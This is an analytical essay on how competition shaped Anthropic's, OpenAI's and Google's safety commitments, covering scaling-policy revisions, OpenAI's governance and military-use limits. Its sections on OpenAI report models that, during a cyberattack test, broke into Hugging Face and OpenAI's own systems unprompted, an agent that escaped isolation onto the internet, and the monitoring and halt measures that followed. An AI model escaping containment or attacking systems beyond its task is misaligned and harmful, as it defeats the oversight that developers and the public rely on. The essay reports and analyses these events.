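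It did not hold in every detail. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard earlier in the same month, so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could manage such a theft and that misuse by large numbers of ordinary users mattered more. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before having to meet it.

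### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped that its policy would also change how other companies behave. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His main evidence comes from recruitment. He says that thousands of people have been through Anthropic's recruitment process and that many joined because of some particular practice. He asks those who accept to tell the firms they turned down which practice it was. "Almost without fail", he writes, those firms become much more interested in it after a few such conversations.

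This is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. Like the cautious customers in the two-firm example, they could make it profitable for companies to keep safeguards. But Amodei does not name the practices or the firms, and he has a strong motive to believe that his company improves its rivals. He also concedes that the effect is strongest when Anthropic leads the industry, and that a leading company makes the whole field move faster.

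Public documents offer better evidence. Within a few months of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and by early 2026 Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had done so. Lawmakers then modeled SB 53 and the RAISE Act on these frameworks. Anthropic was not the only influence, since the British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Publishing a framework is also much easier than keeping Anthropic's promise to pause, and nothing in this record shows that competition for staff or customers made a rival stop work on a model.

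Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, has moved away from the idea that companies compete over the wording of their policies. He now thinks that committed staff at some firms do good work under loosely worded policies, and that other firms feel pressure to match the results they can see. If so, weaker wording does not necessarily mean weaker safeguards, but it gives outsiders less to hold a company to.

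### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the previous version in full. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the entire industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that lag behind capabilities | Pause or delay until they are ready | No general promise to pause |
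| Help for novices with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of model weights by states | A company requirement at the next safety level | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A written case that risks are acceptable | No such threshold |
| What rivals do | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival lacks them | Anthropic will raise its safeguards if all close rivals have them, or if it has a clear lead |

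The row on theft matters because a thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. RAND, an American research organisation, grades defences against such theft from 1 to 5. Williams and Freund describe level 4 as enough to stop state-level attackers. Anthropic now recommends that the industry adopt roughly that level for the more dangerous thresholds, but acting alone it promises only the protections it already has.

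In return, the company agreed to disclose more. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The report must state the overall level of risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals pose much the same danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must then approve the report. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if Anthropic has cut significant material from the public version and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could double the pace of AI progress.

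An appendix contains three conditional commitments. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay its own model if necessary to match their safety. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

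In the two-firm example, a conditional promise of this kind leaves both firms better off, provided each can check on the other. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to do this. Under version 2, Anthropic needed a reason to lower its safeguards, so the stricter ones stayed in place when it was unsure about its rivals, whereas now the weaker ones do.

### The company's three reasons

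Anthropic gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0: ambiguous tests, a hostile political climate and requirements that no company could meet alone.

Anthropic had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and hoped this would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are released before such trials finish. These problems are a good reason to doubt that a threshold will convince anyone else, but a weaker reason to drop a promise about Anthropic's own conduct, since the company had responded to the same ambiguity in May 2025 by taking precautions.

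Karnofsky adds that everyone inside the company knew declaring a higher threshold crossed would bring enormous burdens, so the old policy encouraged them to find reasons why no model had crossed it. The company's record shows signs of that pressure. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do an entry-level researcher's job. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like.

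Anthropic complained that governments had moved slowly and that Washington now put competitiveness ahead of safety. Williams and Freund accept this but argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning much harder for stronger rules.

Anthropic quoted RAND's view that its top level of security, level 5, is "currently not possible" to illustrate requirements that one firm cannot meet. The quotation is weak support, because the industry recommendation in version 3.0 is for roughly level 4. Karnofsky made the argument more candidly. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to secure the models against states by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting them to a similar effect. That is a strong argument that compliance would have been ruinous, but Anthropic had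 promised to pause in exactly that situation.

### Whether the promise was binding

Much of the anger came from people who had heard the promise from Anthropic's staff. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Mowshowitz, who collects these exchanges, also quotes an older one in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that the company would never move them.

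His defence is literally correct, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But others learn little from a promise to stop at a line if whoever made it can move the line on reaching it. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic benefited when people read the policy as a firmer commitment, because this made it easier for those worried about AI to work there or leave it alone. Mowshowitz saw a precedent in Anthropic's earlier, vaguer assurance that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did.

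Karnofsky replied that the scaling policies he helped to design were never mainly meant to produce a voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies build safeguards faster, give regulators practices to copy and spread knowledge about risks. He wished the first version had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky had been consistent about this, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic only in 2025. However, he has a stake in the dispute, since he works for the company and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

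He also thinks pausing alone would backfire, because competitors close behind Anthropic would use the pause to try to attract its staff and investors, and politicians would conclude that the company was alarmist. He doesn't rule out a pause and has written down privately when he would favour one, but outsiders can't hold Anthropic to criteria they haven't seen.

Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 negatively but became more positive. They feared that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would cite its example to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also noted that the company still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They changed their minds largely by comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to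 do safety research. It could have kept the promise and invoked the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down how much its models added to the danger. They preferred the third option, in which Anthropic admitted that it did not intend to pause and published more about the risks.

Even severe critics agree with part of this. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" given Anthropic's aims, and Mowshowitz thanked the company for announcing the change before it had to break the promise. Both think Anthropic should still lose some trust, because people had relied on its word. That seems right, and it is consistent with the GovAI assessment, because outsiders can reasonably put less trust in a company's next promise even if it was right to abandon one it should not have made.

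### Competition as cause or excuse

Anthropic attributes the change to competition. It wrote in version 3.0 that "a collective action problem" drove the change, because if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It did not claim that a rival had met the conditions of the escape clause, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead. Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected to face an expensive choice later.

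A company can be under competitive pressure from a loss it only expects, so this is compatible with competition as the cause. But competition does not explain why Anthropic acted when it did. Karnofsky had considered keeping the old policy until the company needed the escape clause, and thought that would not have been obviously wrong. He preferred to act early partly because he thought the old requirements were already distorting the company's safety work. That objection concerns the policy's design and would apply even to a firm with no rivals.

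If competition had been the only obstacle, Anthropic would presumably have offered to slow down when it was far ahead or when its rivals were equally careful. The appendix to version 3.0 makes roughly that offer, which counts in the company's favour. But Anthropic decides whether the evidence about its rivals is clear enough, and the rivals' unreleased models are secret, so a company looking for an excuse could have written the same clauses.

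Anthropic's decision to drop the written safety case is harder to blame on competition than its decision to drop the pause. The old policy required a safety case once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. Writing one would have been a much smaller burden than pausing, and Anthropic dropped the requirement just as it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached that threshold. The loss is smaller than it looks, though, because Anthropic already published reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and the new Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground.

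Competition probably explains why Anthropic's promise to pause was never going to last. It explains less well why the company withdrew the promise before any rival forced it to. Either way, the promise failed as a safeguard, because Anthropic withdrew it before having to sacrifice anything to keep it.

### METR's reviews

Disclosure was supposed to make up for the lost promise, so the quality of the Risk Reports matters a great deal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has provided the main outside check on them. It had worked with Karnofsky on the original idea of scaling policies, so it already knew the subject. Its first review was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and Anthropic has continued the practice although its policy did not yet require it.

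METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

The next Risk Report, published in August, covered the period up to 15 July. It addressed three dangers: misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

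On 5 November, METR returned to automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that by 15 July Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's public report had described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July, so the public wording was defensible, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had.

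METR also made its own estimate after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate on Anthropic's capability index was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

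Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding research secrets may well improve safety, and it certainly protects the company's lead. Either way, competition has limited the transparency Anthropic offered in place of a pause.

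### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic had meanwhile revised its policy four more times. Version 3.1, of April 2026, made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it thought fit. Later versions let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, contains the current definition of the threshold.

A company can meet it in two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. For example, if a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective computing power, doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase in one year, because two normal years would give 9 × 9. The rate must also be double the fastest the company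 has sustained without such help. It must be plausible that automated research, and not just more staff or computers, explains much of the difference, and further acceleration must seem likely.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The claim is more credible because a false statement in a share prospectus can be costly, but investors may also like to hear that a company's products are improving ever faster.

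The policy did not require a pause. Anthropic had to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also had to test its models systematically for hidden goals and report the results, subject to outside review. Another goal was to become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached that goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Protection against theft by states and a strong argument that the models are safe remained recommendations to the industry. The delay in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced on 30 November, was therefore a separate decision.

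Under version 2, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress would have called for security against state-level theft, and for a pause if Anthropic lacked that security. With those obligations, Anthropic might have been much slower to announce that it had met the threshold, which supports Karnofsky's argument about incentives. The public may have learned of the danger earlier because the announcement committed the company to so little.

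Anthropic may revise the policy again. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes a filing of 2 November in which Anthropic said it was considering changes to the policy to keep the development of frontier models under human control. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

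## OpenAI's duty to humanity and its commercial growth

Anthropic made its promise in a company policy that its managers could rewrite, but OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote the principle into its legal purpose as a charity, which is harder to change. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which critics sent to two state attorneys general in April 2025, quotes OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which state that its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and not to advance "the private gain of any person". Because humanity cannot sue to enforce that purpose, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it has its offices, can do so on the public's behalf.

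Donations could not pay for the computers OpenAI wanted. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary controlled by the non-profit's board. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times what they put in, and anything above investors' caps would go to the non-profit.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI set out its principles in a Charter in 2018. "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," its leaders wrote, using the legal term for a duty to put someone else's interests before one's own. They worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. They promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

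OpenAI's leaders also wrote that they would consider their mission fulfilled if their work helped others achieve it. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a company that actually behaved this way would have an enmity of zero, because it would not mind who won.

OpenAI's charter does not say who would make the judgements needed to act on the promise. It gives one example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years, and leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". Suppose OpenAI's directors thought in 2026 that a rival had a 60% chance of building AGI by 2028. They would still have to decide whether the rival was ahead of OpenAI and careful enough to deserve help, and most of their information would come from managers who own shares in OpenAI. In the kind of close race the charter warns about, nobody can be sure who is ahead. The rival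 would also have to accept the help, and competition authorities might object if two of the largest AI companies stopped competing. No outsider could start the process, so in practice the promise depended on OpenAI's board choosing to act.

By early 2026 such a case was no longer far-fetched. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic largely because of their concerns about safety, and index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that private share sales that April valued Anthropic at around $1 trillion and OpenAI at over $800 billion. Share prices measure expected profits, not how close a firm is to AGI, but OpenAI could no longer assume it was in front. On 26 April, OpenAI published a new statement of principles, which Euronews (2026) compared with the Charter. *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight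 Years* reports that the statement omits the promise to assist a rival. The omission does not quite cancel the promise, but it is hard to imagine OpenAI's directors acting on it now. Competition is the most likely reason, since investors did not fund OpenAI to help Anthropic.

Critics have also pointed to the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) found that the 2024 filing no longer mentioned safety. This omission is weaker evidence, because the shortened statement nearly matches the opening sentence of the mission paragraph in the 2018 Charter.

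### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal power to do this, and the investors had no vote. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

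During those days the board also approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. This is the closest OpenAI has come to joining forces with a safety-minded rival, although the directors were trying to resolve a crisis and were not invoking the Charter.

It is unclear how much the dispute had to do with safety. The law firm that investigated it for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

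Whatever the reason, the board could not use its greatest power once the staff and the main investor opposed it. Amodei's race to the top depends on good researchers being free to choose their employer, but here that freedom let employees defeat a safeguard. They could threaten the board because a wealthier company was ready to hire them all within days.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control. The commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits, and the non-profit would own shares in it. The main pressure was competition for money. OpenAI said it needed much more capital than it had expected and that investors on that scale wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut its planned investment if the change was not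 complete by the end of 2025.

The critics' open letter argued that non-profit control existed to "harness market forces without allowing those forces to overwhelm its charitable purpose". It also told the attorneys general that giving up this control would weaken their ability to protect the public. In May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. This is the clearest case in OpenAI's history of outside scrutiny changing a decision that competition had favoured.

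The attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and the caps on investors' profits disappeared. In return, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
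- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow it.
- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The committee already existed in September 2024, when Peters described its power to delay launches in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. OpenAI had granted that power itself and could have withdrawn it, but now it would have to answer to two attorneys general if it did.

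The foundation's independence is more doubtful. When the deal closed, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The attorneys general gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who weren't on the company's board. The foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate over a halt. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, so a halt that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost it about $13 billion. In a serious dispute, the foundation would have to rely on its power to remove the company's leaders, which had failed in 2023.

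### The clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), like Anthropic's safety framework, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Before releasing a model that reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient.

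However, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" the release and its lack of comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

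Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of requests for help with a pathogen, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 20%. OpenAI could argue that anyone it turns away will use the rival's model, so its strict filters hardly reduce the total risk. If it relaxed them to stop 60%, they would still be much better than the rival's. The argument is reasonable when the rival's model is just as good and just as easy to obtain. But if every careful company made this argument, the most careless developer would set the standard, and the others would stay only a little above it. Requiring a company's filters to stay stricter than its rival's does at least prevent two firms from undercutting each other in turn.

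Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the clause appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing. Competition, or the expectation of it, best explains the clause, since OpenAI was not responding to an incident and no regulator was demanding it.

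OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" by rivals when it judges whether any model's safeguards are sufficient. This passage is less noticed than the clause but may matter more. OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight the group gives this factor, so a careless rival could lower the standard without OpenAI using the clause or meeting its conditions.

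Several people and bodies can stop a dangerous model, at least on paper.

| Who | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews tests and safeguards and recommends a decision | Company leaders appoint its members and can decide without it |
| Chief executive or a delegate | Decides on release and accepts any remaining risk | The board can reverse the decision |
| Foundation's safety committee | Can demand safeguards or halt a release | Relies largely on managers for information |
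| Foundation's board | Appoints and removes the company's directors | Shares most of its members with the company's board |
| Attorneys general | Can enforce the conditions of 2025 | Take no part in decisions about particular models |

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique by a safety researcher, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The critic also noticed that only the cyberattack category, which was the one that mattered in 2026, triggers safeguards against misaligned models.

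### Warnings before the breach

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards reduced to show their full ability. The models also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had warned in its Preparedness Framework that a model able to bypass its isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

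Two employees had also warned top executives months before the breach. In emails that reporters saw for The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the employees wrote that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. This closely resembles what Frimpong called ethics suppression, in which staff can raise an alarm but the company still puts the launch date first.

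OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took every safety report seriously and had slowed some of its research, but recognised that it needed to improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). The employees were anonymous, and nobody can know whether better monitoring would have stopped the breach. But OpenAI's later account supports their main point. The company admitted in August that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every test or training run in which models used tools.

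It is harder to establish how far competition was to blame, since a firm with no rivals can also set deadlines. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some employees had complained about security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. After speaking to top leaders and the board, some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic. Their complaints were mostly about outsiders, including foreign governments, stealing OpenAI's secrets, but they suggest a similar order of priorities. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, though OpenAI had the most incidents of worrying behaviour. The other firms' cases suggest that all four moved too fast, that isolating such models is difficult even for a careful firm, or,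 probably, both.

### The pauses of August and September

After the breach, OpenAI immediately stopped some research and then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), adding that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company cited the breach and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

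OpenAI reported that the pause caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models needed. It did not give the cost in dollars, and outsiders cannot check the 20% estimate. Still, rivals were free to carry on, and OpenAI could have spent that computing power on its products.

It is less clear that OpenAI kept its own rule to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August it determined that Astra "may have critical cyber capabilities". It then let some training and testing continue under tighter security, but kept a significant amount of other work on the model on hold. OpenAI could reply that "may" is not a finding that the model had crossed the threshold, or that its stricter security requirements were the missing standard for safeguards.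 But in April 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and in August 2026 the update was still only planned. By the end of September it had released GPT-6 Astra to the public. The rule probably helped cause a pause, but a shorter and more partial one than its wording suggests. OpenAI did not say whether the foundation's committee took part in the decision.

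The new precautions failed within weeks. In September an agent in training escaped its isolated environment and got onto the internet, and OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). Under the August arrangements, the monitoring system was supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of noticing something suspicious, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the work, so either the system noticed the agent late or staff responded slowly.

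OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). An incident caused this pause too. The New York Times published its report on the ignored warnings on 29 September, nine days after the pause began, so the report cannot have prompted it. OpenAI has since said that the pause set it back against competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and Altman has supported a slower pace for the whole industry.

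Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might count as a further sacrifice, because a share sale would raise money that rivals would have to match. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors evidently did not expect the pauses to do much lasting damage. On the day the warnings became public, OpenAI also presented new products designed to act more independently and signed an accord on AI safety at the White House.

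### A resignation and new rules

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's opinion deserves attention because he knew how the company described its risks to the public and gave up an influential job. But "broken" is too general to check, and none of the changes OpenAI made afterwards clearly resulted from his departure, since it had already promised most of them.

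OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets rules for research, staff use and release to customers. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, and a research job must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers for weaknesses. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

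The Pro-Human AI Declaration called for an off-switch that works "promptly", and OpenAI has now given a figure of 35 seconds for its research systems. This is not directly comparable with the two and a half hours in September, because the 35 seconds start only when someone or something gives the order to stop. A fast switch helps very little if nobody notices an escape until the next morning, so the automatic stop is the more important change.

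OpenAI also wants written safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so for now they are more a goal than a requirement.

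The July and September incidents best explain these rules, since almost every rule addresses something that had just gone wrong. Outside scrutiny probably had some effect too. California's attorney general sued OpenAI two days before the company published the rules. That was too little time to design such a system, and OpenAI had been working on parts of it since August, but a company under investigation has an extra reason to finish the work and describe it publicly.

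No outsider has to confirm that OpenAI's November rules work, and the law does little to make up for this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and EU law, covers models it has released but only some risks from models it uses internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested internally. OpenAI has backed a California bill on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. Unless such checks become compulsory, OpenAI can relax the rules whenever it decides that they cost too much.

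## Military use: the limits set by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

The strongest pressure on AI companies' limits on military use comes from the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. It buys from several AI companies and can move its money to whichever sets the fewest conditions. Google dropped its conditions. Anthropic kept two and lost the department's business, and on the same day OpenAI agreed to a contract that it describes as safer than Anthropic's.

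### Google's pledge and its removal

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The next spring thousands of its employees signed a letter objecting to any part in "the business of war", and dozens resigned, according to Fortune (2018). Days after confirming that it would not renew the contract, Google published a set of AI principles and a list of things it would not build (CBS News, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

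Google ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". More broadly, it ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm and technology whose purpose conflicts with international law or human rights. It said the list "may evolve".

Google's limits were looser than they sounded. A lawyer could have argued that the pledge allowed Project Maven itself, because the main purpose of the project's software was to label vehicles in drone footage. Governments also disagree about which surveillance norms are internationally accepted, and Google named no outsider to judge.

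Google had already given up Maven when it made the pledge, so it did not lose that contract by keeping its word. A better test came that October, when Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. But it also said it lacked the certifications for parts of the contract, so it may have been unlikely to win anyway.

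On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI products it would not build. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, justified the change in a blog post, writing that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. They said companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. Google still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but it no longer excluded any kind of product.

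This is the argument that a worse rival would otherwise win, applied to countries. It supports working with democratic armed forces, but does little to justify dropping a ban on surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and Manyika did not name any project that the list had blocked. Commercial rivalry probably mattered as well. OpenAI had removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and by the end of that year Meta and Anthropic were also offering their models to US defence agencies. Google's staff also had less influence than in 2018. In April 2024 the company had dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

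In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. In December it launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its roughly three million staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Much of the work on such a platform is drafting and research, which Google's 2018 pledge would have allowed, so the company may not have needed to delete its list of banned uses to win either contract.

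### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026 its usage policy allowed defence customers to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its models and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

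In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two bans.

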